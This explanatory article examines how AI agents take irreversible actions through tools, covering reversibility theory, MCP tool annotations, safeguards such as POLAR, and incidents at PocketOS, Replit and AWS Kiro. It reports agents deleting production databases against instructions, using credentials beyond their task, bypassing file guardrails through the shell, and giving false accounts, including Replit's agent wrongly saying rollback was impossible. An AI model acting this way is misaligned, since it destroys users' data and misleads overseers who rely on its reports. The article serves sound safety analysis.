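# Interface checks, staged release and confirmation when AI agents take irreversible actions through tools

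## What happens when an AI agent hands an action to a tool?

An AI agent is a system that uses a learned model, today usually a large language model, to choose a sequence of actions and carry them out through tools. A tool is ordinary software that the agent can call, such as a database query, a file editor, a payment service or an email client. The model by itself only produces text, so the agent can change things in the world only through tools.

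Agents increasingly use tools to change things rather than look things up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which modify something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email, transferring cryptocurrency or steering a drone. Action tools rose from 27% of total use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts, so the figures measure what developers installed, not what agents did with it. Most action tools are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some move money.

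Some of these changes are permanent. An agent that mistakes one target for another can destroy data with a single call, as happened at the software company PocketOS, or send money to a stranger, and its later steps then build on the mistake. Engineers can guard against this in four main ways: make the action reversible, check the call before it runs, hold back its effects and release them in stages, or have a person or another model confirm the action. How well any of these works depends on the handoff, the moment when control passes from the agent to the tool.

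### One tool call, step by step

An online shop might have an AI support agent with two tools. The first, `find_payments`, takes a customer's name and returns the payments on record. The second, `issue_refund`, takes a payment number and an amount and sends that amount back to the card used for that payment. A customer called J. Martin writes that her lamp arrived broken, and a staff member asks the agent to refund the $80 she paid.

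The model starts from its context, which is all the text it receives on that turn: the request, the customer's message, any earlier results, and a definition of each tool. The definition gives a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the fields a call may contain and the type of each. It may also carry labels, such as one that marks the tool as destructive. From this text and its training, the model forms something like a picture of the situation, including who the customer is, which payment is hers and what a refund does. The picture can be wrong about the tool as well as the customer. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that the model receives only the schema and whatever results come back, never the code behind a developer's own tool.

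Next the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. It first calls `find_payments` with the name J. Martin and gets back two $80 payments, numbers 4471 and 4417, because two customers with that name bought the lamp. The model picks 4417, which belongs to the wrong J. Martin, and writes a call to `issue_refund` with that payment number and the amount 80.

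No money has moved yet, because the call is only text until other software acts on it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this surrounding software the *harness*, through which the model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and produces effects outside itself. The harness reads the call, runs the tool or forwards the request to a server that does, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. It repeats this until the model makes no more tool calls. A check can still stop the action at the tool boundary, which is the point between the agent's request and the tool's execution.

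The tool then runs with the credentials it is given, such as a password or an access key, which the model need not see. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, makes credentials an input to each request. A server can offer a different list of tools depending on what the caller's credentials permit. But credentials determine only what the caller may do. The shop's key permits a refund on any of the shop's payments, including 4417.

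Finally, the model receives a result. MCP defines two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means the tool encountered a problem, such as a date in the wrong format, a value out of range or a broken business rule. The refund to the wrong J. Martin causes neither error, because the payment exists, the amount matches and the card accepts the money. The tool returns a success message, and the agent writes to the customer that her refund is on its way.

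The information that would have exposed the mistake was available throughout, but it was split between the agent's context and the payment system. The agent's context showed that the refund was for this customer's broken lamp, while the payment system held the cardholder's details and the order behind payment 4417. The call passed very little of this information between them. An MCP call consists of a tool name and arguments, plus metadata about the protocol version and client software, and the standard has no field for the reason behind the call. A tool's designer can add one, but the same model would fill it in based on the same mistaken understanding.

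Identifiers such as the payment number are especially prone to error. The Model Context Protocol has no session that links one call to the next, so a server that tracks a shopping basket, for example, returns a basket number that the model is responsible for including in later calls. The model likewise carries the payment number from the lookup to the refund in text it generates, and any valid number passes the schema check.

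The same structure is used in robotics, where a learned planner passes a goal, such as a position for the gripper, to a conventional controller that drives the motors. The controller can reach that position to the millimetre even when the planner has misclassified a full glass as empty.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

How much a mistaken call matters depends on what anyone can do about it afterwards. Discussions of reversibility usually start from a definition in classical planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from an explicit description of the world. Under that definition, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the earlier state.

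Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, give a formal version. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true. An action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, a set of facts that it adds and a set that it deletes, so running it produces the new state

a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Take a set of states S. The action is uniformly reversible over S if there is one sequence of actions π, the reverse plan, that can run after *a* and satisfies

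π[a[s]] = s

for every state *s* in S in which *a* can run.

Editing a file under version control is an everyday example. Version control software keeps earlier versions of a file, so the edit removes the fact "the file holds version 1", adds "the file holds version 2", and a restore command reverses both. But the restore command has a precondition, which is that someone saved version 1 in the repository. In states where nobody did, the same edit has no reverse plan, which is why the definition includes the set S. Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances, so its name isn't enough to tell. The name of a general-purpose tool is even less of a guide, because a tool that runs any command an agent types can edit a file in one call and erase the disk in the next.

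Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on which facts the description of the system's state includes. If an email system's state includes only the contents of the sender's folders, sending a message looks reversible, because deleting it from the "sent" folder restores the earlier state. If the state also includes whether the recipient has read the message, no later action can restore the earlier state once they have read it.

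Even when an agent has a way to undo an action, doing so may be costly, and the cost may depend on chance. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other step costs 1. Whatever happens when the agent tries to add an item to the cart, one further step undoes it. Undoing an order takes more steps. If the item has not shipped, the agent can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total cost of 3. If it has shipped, which the agent does not control, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the total rises to 12. The total can be higher still, because the item may become unavailable just as the agent tries to add it again, which sends the agent back to searching, and this can repeat any number of times. The paper suggests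 that an agent could act alone when there is a small, guaranteed bound on the cost of recovery, and turn to a person when there is no such bound.

Many actions have no exact inverse but do have a remedy. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call an action compensable if a later action can leave the world in an acceptable state without restoring the old one. Charging a card is the standard example. A refund returns the money, but both entries stay on the statement, and the customer may have missed a rent payment in between. Gray (1981) had already observed in *The Transaction Concept*, a founding paper of database theory, that once a transaction has taken lasting effect, only further transactions can alter its consequences. If an employer has underpaid someone, for example, the correction is a second payment. Gray compared this to bookkeeping, where accountants correct an entry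 by adding another and never erase the original.

An action is irreversible if its effect is impossible or impractical to undo. Deleting the only copy of some data is a clear case. Sending an email is a more common example, but the literature disagrees about it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both can be right depending on the email, since a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo sending a medical record to a stranger. Irreversible is the safer label for an email tool as a whole, because its designer cannot know in advance which sort of message an agent will send.

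Irreversible calls seem to be rare. In the same study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, or about 8,000. This figure should be treated with some caution because Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, and the company could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. The sample also over-represents long programming sessions full of small file edits, which would push the share down. Even if irreversible calls are rare, the damage from a single one can outweigh everything else the agent did that day.

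### Rolling back the agent and rolling back the world

Zhai and colleagues distinguish between an agent's epistemic state and the world state during a task. The epistemic state is the context and accumulated information the model works from, and the world state is everything the agent's actions have changed outside it. The harness can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting the conversation off at an earlier point, but it can roll back the world state only as far as the actions already taken allow.

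Gray used the myth of Theseus to illustrate the difference between actions that can be undone and actions that can't. Theseus unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string worked as a log, the record of steps that lets a database undo them. It let Theseus reverse his entry into the maze, but not the killing. Gray called actions like the killing "real", and his examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings.

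Confusing the two kinds of state can make matters worse. Suppose the harness crashes just after `issue_refund` has run, and restarts the agent from a copy of the conversation saved a minute earlier. The money has gone, but the conversation contains no record of the refund, so the agent will reasonably send it again. The recovery procedure that Zhai and colleagues propose allows for this by giving the planner the current state of the world as well as the shortened conversation.

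*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that one irreversible mistake can undo hours of correct work, and that no amount of later reasoning can repair it. A model that notices its error one step after the tool call can report it, but is otherwise in much the same position as a model that never notices.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says an agent's behaviour depends on four layers (the model, the harness, the tools and the environment they run in) and argues that safeguards have to account for all of them. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

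Safeguards in the model act earliest. Developers can train a model to look up a record before changing it, or to ask when a request is ambiguous. An agent that asked "which J. Martin?" would have avoided the problem. But the model decides whether to ask using the same interpretation of the request and records that contains the error. If it has not registered that the two payments belong to different people, it will not detect an ambiguity to ask about.

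At the tool boundary, the harness can compare the call with a list of permitted tools, check it against the schema, or show it to a person. The MCP standard recommends that the software on the agent's side prompt the user before sensitive operations and display the arguments. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, a paper that introduces a system for holding back agents' effects, set out formally what limits such checks. A safeguard M observes only part of a task's history H, which they write π_M(H). If a harmful history H and a harmless history H′ look the same to it, so that

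π_M(H) = π_M(H′),

then M cannot reliably decide which of the two to let through. The refund fits this exactly. Had the other J. Martin complained about her lamp, the correct call would have been `issue_refund` with payment 4417 and amount 80, identical to the mistaken one. A check that sees only the call must therefore pass both or block both. To separate them it needs something more, such as the customer's original message.

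A safeguard inside the tool has access to the target itself. Regardless of the agent's reasoning, the refund service can reject an amount larger than the original charge or a second refund on the same payment. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. None of these checks would catch a refund to the wrong J. Martin. If the shop redesigned `issue_refund` to also require the customer's email address, the service could compare it with the address on payment 4417. The two would not match, provided that the agent took the address from the complaint and not from the wrong payment record.

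The last safeguards are logs, backups and compensation, which work after the action has taken effect. Chen and colleagues note that later mechanisms can inspect more of what happened but may no longer be able to prevent it. When the first J. Martin writes again to ask where her money is, the shop will have all the evidence it lacked before. It can pay her the $80 and ask the other J. Martin to return the $80 she received, but it may not get that money back.

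## How does a wrong assumption at the handoff become a loss?

Real losses often involve several false beliefs held in different places, unlike the refund to the wrong J. Martin, which needed only one. The PocketOS deletion is an unusually well-documented example. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a single call to delete the live production database those companies depended on.

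Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the company's data was still missing. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, after Railway had recovered the data. They agree on most of the technical steps but disagree about who should have prevented them.

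### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a login credential that did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files on Railway.

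To do that, the agent needed a credential. It found an API token, a string that works as a password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent the token to Railway's API, which programs use to control the service, along with the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The command had no field for an environment or a reason. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

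The backups disappeared with it. PocketOS went back to the newest one it could still restore, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a data centre failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. In the post, Abdelwahab does not say outright that the data came from those copies, but describes no other copy that could have survived. The deletion had cascaded to the backup records, which in Abdelwahab's words made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer.

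### Who assumed what

The agent later explained that it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging, though this explanation deserves some caution. The identifier in the call was a string of letters and digits that didn't show which environment the volume served. Any valid identifier would have passed, as with payment 4417.

PocketOS assumed that the token covered only domains, but it was an account token, the broadest kind Railway issues, and could do anything the account's owner could. Crane says the token creation process gave no warning. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from August 2025, does tell users that a token tied to their account has access to all their resources. But Abdelwahab concedes that the creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

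Crane also wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, while Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. Abdelwahab's levels limit where a token works, whereas Crane's point is about what it can do there. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only in one environment of one project, so a token for staging could not have touched production. Limiting what a token could do where it did work was harder. When a user called mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's forum whether the API offered read-only access, the answer was that a token should inherit its owner's permissions. Railway does not seem to have offered, as a standard option, a token that could manage production domains but not delete production data.

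PocketOS was also mistaken about its backups. Crane objects that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Railway's *Backups* lists this among the feature's known limitations: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Anyone who had read that line would have known to keep another copy elsewhere. But the line is easy to miss because most people expect a backup to survive the loss of the original.

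Railway assumed that whoever called the API knew what they were deleting. Abdelwahab describes the arrangement as a contract in which the caller authenticates and names an operation, and the operation runs. That is reasonable for a deployment script, because a person wrote the line that deletes the volume and had a purpose in mind. An agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift from the task itself. Railway's servers could not distinguish an agent's request from a script's because the two look identical when they arrive.

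### Why the API deleted at once and the dashboard waited

A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway introduced this waiting period for whole projects in March 2025 because customers kept asking it to recover projects they had deleted by accident, which it could only sometimes do (Railway, 2025).

Abdelwahab does not explicitly say why the API worked differently, but calls the endpoint the agent used "legacy" and says that deployment scripts relied on operations running when called. The delay also seems to have been separate software that ran before the deletion. An earlier Railway post by Abdelwahab shows simplified code for it, which sets a deletion time and marks the volume before anything is deleted. A request sent straight to the old endpoint skipped this step. Railway had therefore already built a safeguard against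 this exact action for the route people use, but it did not cover the route agents tend to use.

Within about a week, Railway changed its API to soft-delete volumes, which hides the data for 48 hours before erasing it. Railway announced the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token can access. An agent with an account token can still start a deletion, but someone now has two days to notice. That would have been enough time at PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

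### Conflicting reports

Early press reports differ on the date, the instruction and the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, carries the date 27 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April. Crane's post supports this, since he calls 23 April the day before the incident and says the deletion happened on a Friday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April.

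The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent was assigned to fix the credential mismatch, but in Crane's account the mismatch was an obstacle the agent met during another task. This difference determines whether the agent chose a bad method for an assigned job or took on a job nobody gave it. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment, while Crane says the task was in staging. Both are partly right, because the task was in staging but a token within the agent's reach gave access to production.

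The reported data loss varies with the date of the report. The OECD entry records "significant data loss", which was true that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message from Crane announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. The often-repeated "30-hour outage" appears to come from the subtitle of Crane's post, where 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and when Crane wrote the post. By then, PocketOS was already running again on the old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* repeats the figure but adds that the full recovery took two days. Together, the reports describe customers who spent a weekend without three months of records and then got them back.

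### What the agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", and several headlines presented it in much the same way.

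The model's explanation is weak evidence of cause because the model wrote it after the event, in reply to a question that already implied fault. By then its context probably contained the rules, the call and the news that production data was gone, so it could have written a fluent admission even if the guess it described had nothing to do with the call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat some of the details cautiously for this reason.

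The agent's reply is better evidence of its instructions than of why it acted. Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, so the agent had probably been instructed not to take this kind of action and took it anyway. To find out why, an investigator would need the session log, including the files the agent read, any lookup of the volume, and any reasoning it wrote before the call.

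### Replit: an instruction that nothing enforced

An earlier case shows how misleading an agent's account of itself can be. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. On the ninth day the agent deleted the production database, which by SaaStr's count held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

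Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit's software had no setting to enforce it, so commands that broke the freeze still ran. Lemkin had also assumed that the development and production databases were separate, but they were the same, so the agent's experiments acted on live data from the start. SaaStr says the agent ran its destructive commands after its queries returned no results.

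The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not roll the database back. Fortune reported that he tried anyway and recovered the data. A Replit executive told IT Brew that the company had snapshots of the database and that a rollback took one click. SaaStr says the agent's claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin said afterwards that he would challenge such a claim next time.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, giving the agent access to Replit's rollback documentation, and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separation addresses the cause most directly, because an agent that can't reach the production database can't delete it, however it interprets a warning. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would be a true freeze.

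### Kiro: the agent or the permissions?

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) feature for tracking cloud costs went down. The Financial Times later linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, from The Decoder, summarises the newspaper's report. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS would normally require a second person.

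Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It also introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

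Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. An overly broad role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to, and Amazon's reply does not address that reported choice. Neither side offers evidence on whether an engineer with the same permissions would have made the same choice. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no sign of mistakes being more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, so the claim is hard to assess. The case is good evidence that agents inherit access nobody meant them to have, but it supports few conclusions about Kiro's judgement.

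### What 290 reports of file damage show

Well-known incidents are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong, because the press picks the dramatic ones. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files on users' machines. Most (205) were issues filed on GitHub, the site where developers share code and report faults. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

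Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories. They then had an agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own for those 100, and reviewed its output. They sorted the causes by who or what had failed. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

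| Where the failure lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong action | 130 |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 |
| | Instructions from an attacker followed | 21 |
| Harness (218) | Guardrail failed | 147 |
| | Fixed policy, too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User (105) | Automatic approval of everything | 80 |
| | Approval without useful information | 31 |

In the "wrong action" category, the model pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the scope of the task in 50, and misused a tool in 27. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In 28 of the instruction failures, the instruction was no longer in the model's context because the harness had shortened a long conversation to save space. A better model would not prevent those failures, because it would not receive the instruction either.

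Guardrails often failed because the agent had another way to do the same thing. In 77 reports the harness restricted its own file tools but left open the shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. An agent blocked from deleting a file with the delete tool could still do so by typing `rm`. Some policies fixed in advance were too loose to prevent damage, as when agents with free access to a project overwrote credential files in it. Others were so strict that they blocked legitimate work, which pushed people to switch protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The main problem on the user's side was letting every action through without a prompt, which the researchers link to approval fatigue.

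The three totals add up to 491 across 290 reports, about 1.7 per report. The question of whether the agent, the tool or the customer was at fault, as in the arguments over PocketOS and Kiro, often has no single answer.

The study also covers what happened afterwards in the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks. Where the agent's reaction was clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Where the extent of recovery was clear, 40% of cases involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

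None of these figures is a rate, because the study counts reports and nobody knows how many sessions ended without one. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but that difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain more than which is safer. (Anthropic's sample has the opposite problem, because it counts tool calls but doesn't record which ones did damage.) People are also more likely to report a lost dissertation than a file they restored in ten seconds, so the 40% is probably too high for mishaps in general. The 83% figure for users who noticed the harm immediately is probably too high as well, because people who never notice harm don't report it.

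The count of causes has its own bias. People file GitHub issues to get a product fixed, so they have more reason to describe a fault in the harness than to discuss having approved the command. This could inflate the number of failures attributed to the harness and reduce the number attributed to users. The researchers also built a file system intended to fix the problems they describe, which may have influenced the categories they chose. The list of failure types is still useful, because one credible report is enough to show that a failure can happen.

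### Five kinds of mismatch

Zhong and colleagues classify failures by who or what failed. Asking which belief was false also helps in choosing a safeguard, because each kind of false belief takes different information to expose. The cases so far suggest five kinds.

| Mismatch | What is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The call acts on a different object from the intended one | An agent tries to delete a file named "~" and deletes the user's home directory, for which "~" is shorthand |
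| Wrong scope | The effect reaches beyond the intended object | Deleting a volume also removes its backups |
| Stale state | The belief was true earlier and no longer is | An agent restarts from an old copy of its conversation and sends a refund twice |
| Wrong authority | A credential permits more than its owner thinks | A token made for managing domains deletes a database |
| Wrong belief about recovery | People expect an undo that does not exist, or give up on one that does | Replit's agent tells Lemkin that a rollback is impossible |

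A wrong target can be hard to distinguish from a wrong scope. Abdelwahab says the PocketOS agent called `volumeDelete` on a production volume, which makes the target wrong. The agent's own explanation raises the possibility that staging and production shared the volume, which would make the scope wrong. Either way, preventing the loss would have required checking what depended on the volume before the agent deleted it.

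False beliefs about recovery do damage whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Someone who expects to be able to undo a mistake takes fewer precautions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, docrocket-mad had lost a business's records to a command run inside the database and asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume. The volume was intact and only its contents were gone, so Railway could not help without backups that the customer had made. Someone who wrongly believes that the data is gone may stop looking for it, as Lemkin nearly did.

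One mistake often sets up the next. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that corrupted a settings file while installing a tool and then deleted the file, losing every saved configuration and token. The chain was longer at PocketOS. The agent decided to fix a login problem by deletion, so it searched for a credential that could delete. The token it found had excessive authority, so the call succeeded on the wrong target and the agent had no reason to reconsider. A token limited to staging would have produced an error showing that the volume was not part of staging.

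The errors continued after the agent had stopped. Because the recent backups appeared to be gone, PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy of its database. Customers who had signed up since then were missing from it, but Stripe, the company's payment processor, kept billing them. A person or an agent cleaning up that weekend could have found subscriptions with no matching account in the database and cancelled them, even though they belonged to paying customers.

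## Which actions can be undone, and who says so?

People and agents at PocketOS and Replit were wrong about what they could recover. To avoid this mistake, an agent or its harness needs to know beforehand whether anyone could undo a tool call. The simplest source of this information is a label that the developer attaches to the tool.

### Labels on tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has labels of this kind, called annotations. A post by its maintainers describes four "hints", each either true or false (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

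| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What the agent's software might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | A second identical call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | true | Check the results for untrusted content |

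The defaults are cautious, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that can change things, destroy data, have a further effect if called again and reach outside parties. The four hints joined the standard in March 2025. The latest revision came out in July 2026, and *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025), a developer's guide with later updates, lists the same four.

In practice, many servers (the programs that offer tools) don't provide annotations, and clients (the programs on the agent's side) vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. The maintainers say that no client shows the annotations in the prompt that asks a person for approval.

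The server's developer writes the labels, and a careless or dishonest developer can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. During the original discussion of the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the compromise they reached, clients must distrust the hints unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. The Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. But most clients trust any server that the user has installed.

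Even when a developer labels a tool honestly, the label doesn't show whether its actions can be undone. The destructive hint distinguishes deleting and overwriting from adding, and the maintainers advise developers to set it to false for tools that only add. Sending an email adds a message and making a payment adds a transaction, so a developer who followed this advice could label both tools non-destructive. Overwriting a file under version control counts as destructive but is easy to reverse. A client that asked for confirmation only when the hint was true would ask before overwriting the file but not before making the payment.

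A fixed label is also too coarse, because the same call can be recoverable for one customer and final for another. For example, deleting a Railway database volume can be final for a customer whose only backups are the ones Railway keeps with the volume, while a customer with a separate backup loses some time and any changes made since the last copy.

Whether a deletion can be undone can also depend on the interface used. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion when its API allowed none. Railway later added a waiting period to the same API operation, so a label that correctly marked it as final in April would have been wrong in May.

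A group of MCP developers is considering whether software should evaluate some annotations when a call arrives instead of fixing them in the tool's definition. A server could then check for a separate backup before reporting whether the action can be undone.

### Four classes and a ratio

Zhai and colleagues add a fourth class, idempotent (I), to the reversible (R), compensable (K) and irreversible (X) actions described earlier. They call an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, as reading a file does.

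MCP uses "idempotent" differently, to describe a tool that can change things but changes nothing further when the same call is repeated. Deleting the same volume twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so MCP's hint would be true for a deletion that Zhai and colleagues would class as irreversible. Anyone who combined the two schemes carelessly could mistake a permanent deletion for a harmless lookup.

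From the classes they compute a reversibility ratio for a whole task T:

ρ(T) = (number of available tools in class I or R) / (number of available tools).

Suppose the online shop's agent has five tools. `find_payments` and `read_message` are in class I. `add_note` is in class R because the agent can remove the note. `email_customer` is in class K, at least in this scheme. `issue_refund` is in class X, where Zhai and colleagues put settled financial transactions. The ratio is 3/5, or 0.6.

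A designer can calculate the ratio ρ before the agent starts, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Zhai and colleagues infer from it that a run of *n* steps should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are hard or impossible to undo, which is four for ten steps in the shop. The inference works if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but a typical refund might take eight lookups, one note and one refund, so only one of the ten actions would be hard to undo. The ratio can also improve without making anything safer. If the shop added five more lookup tools, ρ would rise to 0.8, but a mistaken refund would be just as hard to undo.

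The classes are more useful than the ratio. Zhai and colleagues use them when a user changes the instructions during a task. Their procedure scans the record of the task for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, then rolls back to just before that action, keeping the earlier work.

They tested this in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps. The results were about as good as starting again, and the agent threw away 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But every simulated tool came already labelled with its class, so the experiment supports the value of correct labels but doesn't show how to get them for real tools.

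They conclude that only changing the tools can make actions easier to undo, for instance by adding an operation that cancels an earlier one.

### Finding the way back before acting

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo a tool call before running it. It depends on a human curator, who writes down in advance how to reverse each tool that changes data. The curator chooses among five relations, each of which gives a score for one step of the recovery.

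| What the curator declares | Score φ |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses this one | w |
| The action is reversible if a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect on outside parties | 0 |

Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, up to 1, and the loss is a number from 0 to just under 1 that represents something like a cancellation fee. POLAR also keeps a description of the current state, which it rebuilds at each turn from the database and the calls the agent has made, without using the model's own account of events.

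When the agent proposes a call, POLAR works backwards to find a sequence of recovery steps, which Kang and colleagues write as π. The sequence scores only as well as its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose an airline agent proposes to book a flight and buy a seat upgrade. With made-up values, cancelling the flight has w = 1 and a loss of 0.1, for a score of 0.9. Refunding the upgrade has w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.3, for a score of 0.665. The sequence scores 0.665, so POLAR blocks the call and records the upgrade as the reason.

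The curator therefore decides what counts as reversible. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that writing the entries by hand makes the assumptions easy to inspect but doesn't make them correct. A language model may draft entries, but POLAR doesn't use them while they remain drafts. The recovery sequence is only a hypothesis, because nobody runs it before the action and POLAR doesn't fully simulate the state the action would leave behind.

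Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, industry and safeguard. Average task reward was higher with POLAR than with no safeguard in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest models scored lower. Those two models' rewards fell by more than half on the retail tasks, from 0.455 to 0.213 for gpt-oss-120B and from 0.383 to 0.173 for Qwen3.5-27B.

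One plausible reason is that customers sometimes want irreversible actions. A shopper who asks for a refund wants it to be permanent, but POLAR responds to a blocked call with a fixed refusal. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm, but they have no verified reward results for it.

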